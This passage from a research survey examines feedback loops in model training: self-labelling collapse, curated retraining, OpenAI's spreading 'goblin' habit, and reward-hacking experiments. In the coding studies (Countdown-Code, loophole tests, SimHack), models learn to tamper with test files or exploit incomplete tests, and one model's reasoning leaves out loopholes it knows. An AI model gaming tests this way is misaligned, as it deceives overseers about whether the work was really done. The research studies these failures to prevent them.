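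Better evidence for feedback comes from experiments in which the labels don't change with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues collected votes once from the original model and kept them fixed during training. Training was much more stable, and performance was comparable to that with changing votes. The fixed labels included the original model's mistakes, so those mistakes weren't enough to cause the collapse. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the true labels with each model's most common wrong answer, again fixed in advance, and the Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science.

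Wilson and colleagues report a drawback to using labels from a frozen model. These labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but training on them produced far less of the update that true labels would have produced. Fixed labels may slow learning while preventing drift. This would fit both findings, but the studies used different models and neither tested this explanation.

Repeating questions is not always harmful. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, without using the true answers, and tested it on the same problems. Its samples came to agree on nearly every problem, yet accuracy stayed high. The updates stop once all the samples agree. The team suggests that training on a large dataset doesn't settle in this way because it keeps reaching questions on which the samples still disagree.

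### Rewards for confidence

A program can also reward the model's confidence without taking a vote. One such reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the answer. In the test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, updates from this reward had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with true-label updates, or 0.97 after a correction for answer length. On two Llama models, the corrected value was 0.76 to 0.79. Wilson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a preference for the same kind of answer on every question, which makes the errors add up.

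Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried. In mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it collapsed after about 200 updates, while training on majority voting did not. A cosine of 0.97 is a small initial deviation, so the deviation probably has to accumulate or grow during training to cause the collapse.

Confidence rewards don't clearly form an escalation loop, because under GRPO, which the team used, doubling every confidence score would leave the update unchanged. But GRPO's normalisation may make collapse more likely in another way. Confidence scores nearly always differ a little, even when all the samples agree and agreement rewards would be identical, and GRPO scales these small differences up to full-sized advantages.

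### Stopping early and buying labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, as a labelled validation set. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same update as on the test sets, so stopping there kept most of the gains. The jump in reward and KL divergence could signal the collapse without labels, but it happens during the decline in accuracy, not before it.

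Training on the easiest third of DAPO also helped. It avoided collapse over three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with true labels. The team chose these questions either by the original model's accuracy or by how large a majority of its answers agreed, and the second method requires no labels.

Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded solutions whose intermediate steps already point to the final answer, because correct solutions tend to have this property. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with this reward, 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with true labels under GRPO. The advantage over majority voting is two problems. The model's own probabilities still determine the reward, so a few good results don't rule out a later failure.

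Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied how to obtain a limited number of true labels during training. In their majority-vote runs on three Qwen3 models, the accuracy of the voted labels fell steadily before performance collapsed. Excluding the questions with wrong labels kept training stable, which suggests that wrong votes caused the collapse. Identifying those questions required the true answers, though, so excluding them isn't itself a practical remedy.

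Their method prioritises questions where the true label would change the update most. It measures this change as the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed with the voted label and one with the true label. Suppose six of ten samples give the same wrong answer. If two of the other four are correct, the distance is about 5.7. If none is correct, it is about 3.2, because the true label would cancel a harmful update without supplying a correct solution to reinforce. Choosing questions by this distance improved performance more than the other selection rules tested, including random choice, and runs using those rules still collapsed.

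Computing the distance requires the true label, so a practical version has to predict the distance. Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers on features such as the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. The first estimates whether the voted label is right, and the program keeps the votes rated most reliable. The second estimates the distance for the remaining questions, and the program buys labels for those with the highest estimates and drops the rest.

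With true labels for 20% of the questions, this method consistently beat majority voting and closed much of the gap to training with all the true labels. A dataset the size of DAPO would need about 3,500 true labels, twenty times as many as early stopping used. But correct labels can raise accuracy above the best that majority voting reaches, which early stopping can only preserve.

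## Retraining on selected outputs, within and across model generations

In majority-vote training, the model's own answers supply the reward. People can also supply it through *curation*, which means choosing which generated outputs enter the next round of training data. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, and the user can request a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains images that users picked this way, and developers can train later models on it.

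Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when developers repeat this process many times. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A user picks one. The probability of picking output x is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K outputs, where the score r measures how much users like an output.
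3. Developers train the next model to reproduce the distribution of the picks.

If two images score 1 and 0, the user picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The developers don't need to know the scores, because the picks reflect them.

### From choices to a tilt

After one round, the probability of output x is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · E[K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(xᵢ)))]

where the sum covers the other K − 1 outputs. The factor that multiplies pₜ(x) is always below K, so with four options no output can become more than four times as common in one round.

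As K grows, the sum in the denominator approaches K times the average of exp(r), and the factor approaches exp(r(x))/E[exp(r)]. Each round is then an exponential tilt with λ = 1. After t rounds,

pₜ(x) = p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)) / Z

Ferbach and colleagues point out that the model after t rounds of picking and retraining is the best policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore apply the same pressure as one fully optimised run with β = 0.1, even though nobody chose β.

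With very many options, curation isn't an escalation loop, because the total pressure grows with the number of rounds, not with the score. If someone swapped in a better model before the sixth round, that round would still apply λ = 1.

With only a few options, the pressure does depend on the score. Suppose users like some outputs, which score 1, and not others, which score 0. The table gives the λ that one round applies, calculated from the formula above. (This is a derivation, not a published result.)

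| Options shown | Liked outputs near 0% | Liked outputs at 50% | Liked outputs near 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each output counts toward the total in the denominator of its own selection probability. A liked output adds more to that total, which slightly reduces its advantage. This effect is smaller when the other options are good, so selection is somewhat stronger for a better model, creating a weak escalation loop. The loop can't run away because the pressure in each round never exceeds 1.

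### Where repeated choice leads

If the scores have an upper limit, Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest score the initial model can reach. As with an ordinary tilt, progress depends on how much the scores vary. The average can't exceed exp(r*), so all the increases together are finite, and the variance must shrink to zero. In the end, every output has the top score.

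The final model produces only the top-scoring outputs, provided that the initial model had some chance of producing them. These outputs keep their initial relative proportions, as they do under exact tilting, so curation can't remove a false answer that users like as much as a true one. This assumes that each new model exactly matches the distribution of selected outputs. With a finite number of selections, chance would also shift the proportions, and rare outputs could disappear.

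The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, and the program kept 2,500 for retraining. When the score was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes.

In a second experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence in its top-ranked class. This score was designed to favour no class, yet the classes became steadily more unequal. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so selecting for confidence also selected for those classes.

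### Mixing in reference data

New training sets usually contain human work as well as generated outputs. Let α be the share of training data that comes from a fixed reference source, such as real photographs or the initial model's outputs. The next model is then a mixture:

pₜ₊₁ = α · p_ref + (1 − α) · (distribution of the picks)

(Ferbach and colleagues instead use λ for the ratio of generated to reference data, which is not the optimisation pressure.)

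Reference data limits how far the score can rise. If users like 10% of the reference outputs and choose among unlimited options, the share of liked outputs settles at 14% when α is 80%, 34% when α is 50%, and 86% when α is 10%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the average of exp(r) stays above its reference value when training starts from the reference distribution. The bound is loose. With α at 50% in the same example, it is only 0.7 percentage points, while the calculated rise is 24 points.

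They also limit how far the model can move from the reference. Suppose that no output is more than M times as common as it is in the reference data. Since curation multiplies a probability by at most K, the next model's ratio is at most α + (1 − α)KM. If (1 − α)K is below 1, repeating this step can never take the ratio above

α / (1 − (1 − α)K)

With four options and 90% reference data, this limit is 1.5, so the KL divergence from the reference is at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats. With four options, this argument works only if more than 75% of the data comes from the reference source.

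In the CIFAR-10 experiment with classifier confidence, the team also tried mixing two-thirds real photographs with one-third curated images. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

When nobody selects the outputs, mixing in real data can keep a retrained model close to the best achievable one. An earlier proof established this for mixtures in which less than a third of the data is generated. Ferbach and colleagues extended the result to any generated share below 100%, provided that the best achievable model fits the real data closely enough. With curation, even a model that matched the real data perfectly would change when retrained, because users would prefer some of its outputs to others.

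### When better models supply more of the data

The feedback loop is stronger if better models supply more of the later training data. For example, people might publish more images from a generator they like, so its outputs would appear on more of the web pages that developers collect for the next dataset.

As an illustration, suppose that users like 1% of the reference outputs and again choose among unlimited options. The next dataset contains 10p curated outputs for every reference example, where p is the share of the model's outputs that users like. A model with p = 1% then supplies about 9% of the data, and one with p = 50% supplies 83%.

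In this process, the share of liked outputs has stable points at about 1.3% and 83%, with a tipping point near 5.5%. A model that starts at 5% falls towards 1.3%, while one that starts at 6% climbs to 83%. If the curated share were instead fixed at 9%, the process would settle at 1.2% from either start.

Users select just as strictly among the outputs at every value of p, so the λ of the curation step doesn't change, but the weight of the selected outputs in the whole dataset increases. Ferbach and colleagues don't measure whether this happens in practice. They cite evidence that large web datasets contain generated images, but the loop also requires the share of generated images to rise when a model improves.

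### Small errors in the score

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to users who disagree with one another and choose inconsistently. It also examines how much the result changes if every score shifts slightly.

Without reference data, a tiny change in scores can completely change the final result. Suppose a model produces two images equally often, with scores of 1.00 and 0.99. Repeated curation eventually leaves only the first. If the second image's score were 0.02 higher, only the second would remain, so the two final models would have no output in common.

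Such a small difference takes many rounds to matter, however. With unlimited options, a gap of 0.01 gives the better image 52.5% of the total after 10 rounds, and 73% after 100. The effect would barely show after a few generations of models. A process with hundreds of rounds, or with larger errors in the scores, would be more affected.

Reference data removes this instability when there is enough of it. If α is above (K − 1)/K, Zhao and colleagues prove that the process converges to a single distribution from any start. Each round multiplies the distance from that distribution by at most ρ = K(1 − α). If no score shifts by more than η, then at most a share

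ηρ / (4(1 − ρ))

of the total probability moves to different outputs, however many rounds follow. With four options, 90% reference data and shifts of up to 0.1, this is at most 1.7%. With 76% reference data, the bound rises to 60%, which is too loose to be useful.

With unlimited options, much less reference data can be enough. Under mild conditions, the process converges with any positive share of reference data if the reference source sometimes produces top-scoring outputs. Stability under small shifts in the score requires a similar condition on α.

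This makes the requirement for a finite number of options look odd, because it becomes stricter as K grows and then nearly disappears when K is infinite. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the process converges below their threshold. It does converge if outputs have only two possible scores, because the curated share of liked outputs is then an increasing, concave function of the current share. A fixed mixture with any positive amount of reference data therefore has one stable point and no tipping point. This argument is new to this report and doesn't settle the general case. The previous example had a tipping point because the mixture changed with the score.

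### Users who choose in bad faith

Some choices may be deliberate sabotage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. A fraction φ of the choices follows the saboteurs' scores, and the rest follow genuine users' scores.

They prove a lower bound on the change in the average of exp(r) for genuine users. One part of the bound grows with the variance of exp(r), as before, and the other depends on the covariance between genuine users' exp(r) and saboteurs' exp(r). The average is still guaranteed to increase if saboteurs tend to favour outputs that genuine users like, but a negative covariance removes this guarantee.

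The score may still rise without that guarantee. Suppose saboteurs reverse the scores, giving 0 to liked outputs and 1 to the rest, and everyone chooses from unlimited options. If saboteurs make 20% of the choices, the share of liked outputs still climbs to 100%. If they make more than about 27%, the share levels off below 100%, and at 40% it settles near 72%.

Targeted changes to preference data can do more damage than random ones. On CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang simulated users who ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, then altered the recorded preference in 20% of the image pairs. When an algorithm chose the pairs that would distort the learned preferences most, the average score fell round after round, and the model came to produce mostly the three least popular classes. When they altered pairs at random, the score rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, with large differences between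 runs.

Mixing in real photographs moved the classes back towards their original proportions rather than towards what users preferred. Reference data can limit the damage from bad choices, but it contains no information about which outputs users want.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a case from deployed language models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

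The habit grew with GPT-5.4. It was far more common when ChatGPT users chose the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which may have been part of the reason.

OpenAI then looked for a cause in training by comparing outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with the creature words, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

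The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, creature words also became more common in samples without those instructions, by nearly the same relative amount. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, and proposed a loop with five steps:

| Step | Evidence that OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed a reward for this |
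| 2. Some rewarded outputs contain the verbal habit | The reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| 3. The habit becomes more common in outputs sampled during training | Mentions rose both with and without the Nerdy instructions |
| 4. Developers use generated outputs for supervised fine-tuning | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" |
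| 5. The model becomes more likely to use the habit | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, but no published test identifies the cause |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit.

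The increase in GPT-5.5 fits the proposed loop, but it has another possible explanation. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, so the old reward may have acted on the model directly. In that case, the habit could have grown without fine-tuning on earlier outputs.

Copying outputs doesn't amplify a habit by itself. If 1% of a model's outputs mention goblins and developers fine-tune on a random sample of them, a model that copies the sample exactly will also mention goblins 1% of the time. The habit grows only if selection favours it or if it spreads to situations where it was previously rare. OpenAI could test the loop by training two copies of a model with the same reward, one on the original fine-tuning data and one with the creature examples replaced by similar examples without creatures, but it has published no such comparison.

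The habit also spread unevenly. According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky and 265% with Friendly, but fell with Efficient and Professional. The habit may therefore have become associated with playful language in general, which would still be transfer.

These figures do not measure optimisation pressure, and the habit would also grow over successive rounds if the pressure stayed constant. To establish an escalation loop, OpenAI would have to show that a higher score made later training favour high-scoring outputs more strongly. The published evidence shows that the habit grew and that a reward favoured it, but the feedback through fine-tuning is a plausible inference.

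### Models that help to build their successors

Models can also affect later generations by doing some of the research that produces them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would keep accelerating progress without more human researchers or computing power. They find that it would if the product of three responses exceeded 1: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research effort. Using existing estimates for the first two, they calculate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that it raises productivity by 9%, which makes the product about 0.6, too low to sustain an acceleration, though the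 feedback appears to be strengthening. The estimate relies partly on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. This loop also differs from an escalation loop because faster research need not make any training run favour its proxy score more strongly.

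## Coding experiments, longer reasoning and how a loop is identified

A verbal habit like OpenAI's goblins can spread during training while the optimisation pressure stays constant, and so can cheating on tests. To show that rising scores made the training push harder, an experiment needs:

1. a measure of pressure that doesn't include the score
2. an intervention that breaks the link from the score to the pressure
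3. a comparison run that holds the pressure fixed

This standard follows from the definition of an escalation loop and isn't a published protocol. Recent experiments on coding models and on reasoning length meet parts of it.

### Why a steep curve isn't enough

Feedback through sampling makes progress slower at the start of a run than later, so in principle the shape of a training curve could reveal it. But constant pressure can produce a similar shape if the learning rate rises during the run. A long flat stretch can also be due to chance, since training can't reinforce a rare behaviour until a sample contains it.

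When optimisation pressure is measured by update size, every ordinary on-policy run has some feedback at low pass rates, so finding it in a coding experiment would be unsurprising. Measuring how much it contributes is more useful than showing that it exists.

One possible measure of pressure is how far each update shifts probability from the failing outputs to the passing ones in a stored set. The set never changes, so the measure doesn't rise merely because the model now passes more often.

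The experimenter could hold the pressure roughly fixed by giving every batch the same mix of outcomes, such as 8 passing and 56 failing outputs per prompt, whatever the current pass rate. GRPO's standard deviation then stays at 0.33. If an ordinary run overtakes this one from the same start, feedback through sampling probably sped it up. When successes are rare, the comparison requires many samples. At a pass rate of 0.1%, finding eight passing outputs for one prompt takes about 8,000.

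Some earlier experiments broke a coupling and compared the result with ordinary training. Schaul and colleagues cut the link between performance and data, and Shafayat and colleagues froze the voted labels. The coding studies mostly observe runs in which the coupling stays in place.

Papers on reward hacking often say that reinforcement learning amplifies it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, for instance, uses "optimization amplification" for strong search that pushes a policy into regions where the proxy is wrong. Constant optimisation pressure can also do this, so "amplification" doesn't imply a feedback loop.

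### A little cheating in the training data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true objective is easy to check. The model must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. Training rewards a pass in both cases. A separate check compares each answer with the original puzzle, so the researchers can identify which passes are real solutions, information that verifier records lack.

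The team collected about 16,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. In about 1.2% of those, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. These solutions remained because the team filtered only on test results.

Two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning with GRPO learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but it rose in several models within 100 reinforcement learning updates. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

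| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Cheating after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on all 15,599 solutions | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the cheating solutions removed | Near zero |

The 96.3% figure is for the model's most likely answers. With ordinary random sampling, it was 85%. Llama3.1-8B, however, stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

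The last row of the table gives the clearest causal result. Removing a small number of examples before reinforcement learning prevented the cheating, and the model then solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy the team tried. But the removal changes the behaviour that training starts from, not the link between score and pressure.

Growing pressure alone also can't explain why, in some models, cheating displaced correct solutions that the model had previously been able to find. A cheat and a correct solution earn the same test reward, so exact tilting would not make correct solutions decline, however large λ became, unless the small formatting reward in these runs favoured cheats.

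Competition during on-policy learning is a more likely explanation. Moya and colleagues showed that accepted errors can crowd out correct answers with the same reward. Here the errors have a further advantage because one way of cheating works on every puzzle, so reinforcing it on one makes it more likely on the rest. The solution to one puzzle rarely solves another.

Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheats in a fine-tuning dataset of 2,000 examples, setting it at 5%, 10% or 20%. In all three small models, the 5% runs began cheating later than the others. We would also expect this delay under constant pressure. If the runs started out cheating 5% and 20% of the time, the 20% run would be 1.6 units of log odds ahead, and the 5% run would follow the same curve after a delay.

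The final levels are harder to explain that way. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% from each dataset, but Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% with the smallest share of cheats and at 45% to 52% with the larger shares. The gap between the Qwen runs could mean that the training has more than one stable point, or that learning had slowed before the runs converged. Training for longer, or swapping the models halfway through, would help distinguish these explanations.

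Cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that the models had not trained on in these experiments. The team showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another AI model then checked the programs that passed the visible tests for ones written only to satisfy those tests. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' judgements. From the start to the end of the experiments' training, the share of cheating programs rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

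The models cheated on HumanEval in a different way from how they tampered in training, so they seem to have learned something more general than one trick. But an evaluation applies no optimisation pressure, so these figures measure how far the behaviour spread, not whether the pressure grew during training.

Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning reduced it without destroying performance. Penalties of 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward for a detected cheat all brought cheating on the puzzles below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. On HumanEval, the penalties reduced the share of cheating programs from 38% to as little as 15%. Cheating therefore depended on its reward, as one would expect with or without a loop. The study measures the true objective unusually well, but it doesn't measure optimisation pressure separately or include a run that holds the pressure fixed.

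### Abilities that appear before hacking

A model might need to learn several skills before it can exploit a test. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for these skills in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct as it trained on 3,200 programming problems. Its reward was the fraction of tests it passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. A complete suite, which training didn't use, measured the true objective.

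The share of programs passing the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 49% near update 100 and then fell to 12%. Hacking, defined as scoring at least 80% on the incomplete tests and below 10% on the complete ones, levelled off at about 65%.

Throughout training, the researchers asked the model questions about a fixed set of programs. Two other AI models scored the answers, and human annotators agreed with 92% of the combined labels they checked. The table shows the update at which each ability passed a preset threshold.

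| Update | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judging whether a program solves the problem |
| 47 | Predicting whether the tests will accept it |
| 103 | Explaining how a loophole could produce a pass |
| 164 | Sustained hacking, in at least 25% of outputs |

Nearly a third of the loophole explanations the model gave when asked directly were absent from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

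The combined measure of the three abilities helped to predict later hacking. Some versions of the model hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on this measure, and 20 updates later they hacked 37% of the time. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but scored low hacked only 25% of the time after another 20 updates. However, the measure could predict hacking without being part of a feedback loop, because training could build the abilities first and the behaviour later under constant optimisation pressure.

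The researchers then copied the model at about update 180, when it hacked 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards.

| Reward after update 180 | Hacking | Combined ability score, initially 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tests, as before | Rises towards 65% | 0.78 |
| Complete tests | Falls to 3% | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | Falls to 4–7% | About 0.15 |

In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Sixty updates later, between 49% and 61% of outputs exploited the one left open. The model became better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 updates before it began to rely on it. Closing loopholes changed what the reward favoured instead of varying the score under a fixed reward, so these results can't show whether a higher score strengthens the next update.

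The rebound looks more like escalation. After the model had trained for 80 updates on the complete tests, the researchers brought back the faulty ones, and it returned to sustained hacking in 22 updates. It had needed 164 the first time, about 7.5 times as many.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model restarted from a hacking rate of 3% and had probably started the original run much lower. A fairer comparison would count only the updates that the original run took to get from 3% to 25%. Still, a constant push can't account for both periods. To go from 3% to 25% in 22 updates, the log odds of hacking must rise by about 0.11 per update. At that rate, a run that took 164 updates to reach 25% would have started with a hacking rate of about seven in a billion, which is so low that training would almost certainly never have sampled a hack to reinforce.

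So the push towards hacking must have been weaker, or absent, for much of the original run. Hacks may have been too rare to appear in the samples. Or the model may have first had to learn how to hack, and training on the complete tests didn't erase that skill. The ability score hardly fell during that training, which supports the second explanation. If it is correct, the rebound came from retained skill, without any increase in optimisation pressure.

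Beigi and colleagues could have tested the loop more directly with a method they already had. They found directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these directions reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a coding test fell only from 61% to 59%. An experimenter could compute the next training update with and without the removal, then compare how strongly each update pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs. The comparison would have to account for the change in the mix of outputs, because the removal also increased ordinary failures. The published results don't include the effect of the removal on the next update.

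### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing of hacking across 325 training runs, far more than the other two studies. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Each problem had one of two loopholes. One let the model supply its own weak tests, and the other let it tailor a program to the visible examples. *Onset* is the first update at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack.

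A higher hacking rate before training didn't reliably mean an earlier onset, and even runs with identical settings could differ considerably. The team therefore built a simulator that predicts a range of onset times for a planned run.

The simulator replaces the language model with three probabilities for each prompt: a correct output, a hack, or anything else. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of outcomes from the current probabilities.
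2. Weight each outcome by its reward relative to the other outcomes for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
3. Change the log odds of correct outputs and hacks on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities.

Let Δ be the total change in the log odds since training began. Leaving out a smoothing term, each update is

new Δ = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes in the batch. The b term adds a push, while the A term strengthens or weakens a change that has already accumulated.

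The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and then froze its parameters. They tested it on eight training plans for the larger model, with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when using five real runs of a plan to predict the other five. The simulator also ranked the plans well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onset.

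One of the eight plans, which used a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero for both methods. This probably means hacking never took over during training, since the team recorded the last update as the onset in such runs. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

Because the simulator's parameters are frozen, a given batch of outcomes has the same effect on a given accumulated change at any point in the run, apart from the smoothing and the learning-rate schedule. Hacking can still rise suddenly without the training rule becoming more aggressive, because a policy that hacks more produces more hacks to reinforce.

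But the simulator's success doesn't rule out an escalation loop either. The simulator includes feedback through sampling, and its A term can let an existing tendency enlarge its own next change. A researcher could remove each source of feedback in turn, for example by keeping the number of hacks per batch fixed while their probability rises. The simulations don't need a language model, so this comparison would take very little compute. If the predictions stayed just as accurate, the feedback wouldn't be needed to explain the onset. Deng and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

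They did change the number of outputs sampled per prompt in real runs, and found that sampling more outputs can make the onset earlier. A larger group of outputs is more likely to contain a rare hack, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. It also provides more data per update. Each update uses four times as many outputs at 64 per prompt as at 16, so if the onset came after half as many updates, training would still have used twice as many outputs by then.

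Hacking also began earlier than under many other orders when training started with the problems the model could already solve most often. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. Another possible explanation is an escalation loop, in which early success strengthens the later push towards hacks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because changing the order also changes which problems the model sees when the learning rate is high.

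The team used the simulator to select four orders designed to delay hacking, then tested them in real training. The onset of hacking came on average 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. Before the onset, the rate of correct programs without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. These experiments intervene on the timing of hacking, and the repeated runs make them more convincing than a single curve, but there is still no comparison run with fixed pressure.

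### Do models reason longer because they succeed?

The growth of reasoning during training looks like another self-strengthening process. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well, but that its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. Its answers also grew longer throughout training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says DeepSeek linked this to the model's increasing ability to solve harder problems.

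Longer reasoning would form a loop if it solved more problems and the resulting rewards led the model to reason for even longer. Using 5,000 tokens on a problem instead of 500 increases the effort spent on an answer, but it does not increase λ, the strength with which training favours high scores. Length can keep growing while λ stays constant. For this to be an escalation loop, the longer answers would also have to strengthen the next update.

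*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points to a simpler reason for some of the growth. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. In the earlier group of ten, a correct answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one has −0.5. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a weight of −0.005 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.0005. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones.

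The paper's comparison with Dr. GRPO, which removes this division, suggests that both explanations are partly right. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms, so the division can't be the only cause. Later, when the reward was improving more slowly, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. A Llama model given extra training on mathematical text showed a similar difference. These results don't isolate the effect of the length term either, because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once.

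The bias may extend beyond GRPO. The same researchers found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's mathematical definition doesn't include it. Some replications of DeepSeek's result used such implementations, so finding the same growth with PPO doesn't rule out the bias.

Other studies also find the growth mainly in wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to a small sample of 100 grade-school mathematics questions before training and after 100 updates with GRPO. The average correct answer stayed at 212 tokens, while the average wrong answer grew slightly, from 281 to 295. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers from a Qwen model trained with GRPO were much longer than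 correct ones. But harder questions tend to need more work and lead to more errors, so a difference in length alone doesn't prove that the division caused it.

Papers disagree about how strong the bias is. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard problems produce many wrong answers, which make answers longer until the model solves most of the problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also predicts that low accuracy lengthens answers and high accuracy shortens them, but describes the effect as minor in GRPO because the influences of correct and wrong answers roughly balance.

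The advantages in the group of ten support the idea of a balance. The two correct answers contribute a total of +4, and the eight wrong ones contribute −4. Each wrong answer gets a smaller weight when there are more of them, so a low pass rate doesn't by itself give wrong answers more total influence. If accuracy affects length in the proposed way, the feedback is negative, because higher accuracy weakens the push towards longer answers.

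Length bias also does not fully explain how these models improve. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the effects of learning from correct and wrong answers, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the comparison with the unbiased version of GRPO.

### Separating length from success

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that a model's reasoning kept getting longer even on problems it already solved every time. If success on a problem made the model reason longer on it, length should have stopped growing there, because extra length could no longer earn extra reward. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another stretch of reasoning, became more common on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones. The paper attributes this to the model using the same parameters for all problems, so learning to reason longer on hard ones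 makes the habit more common everywhere.

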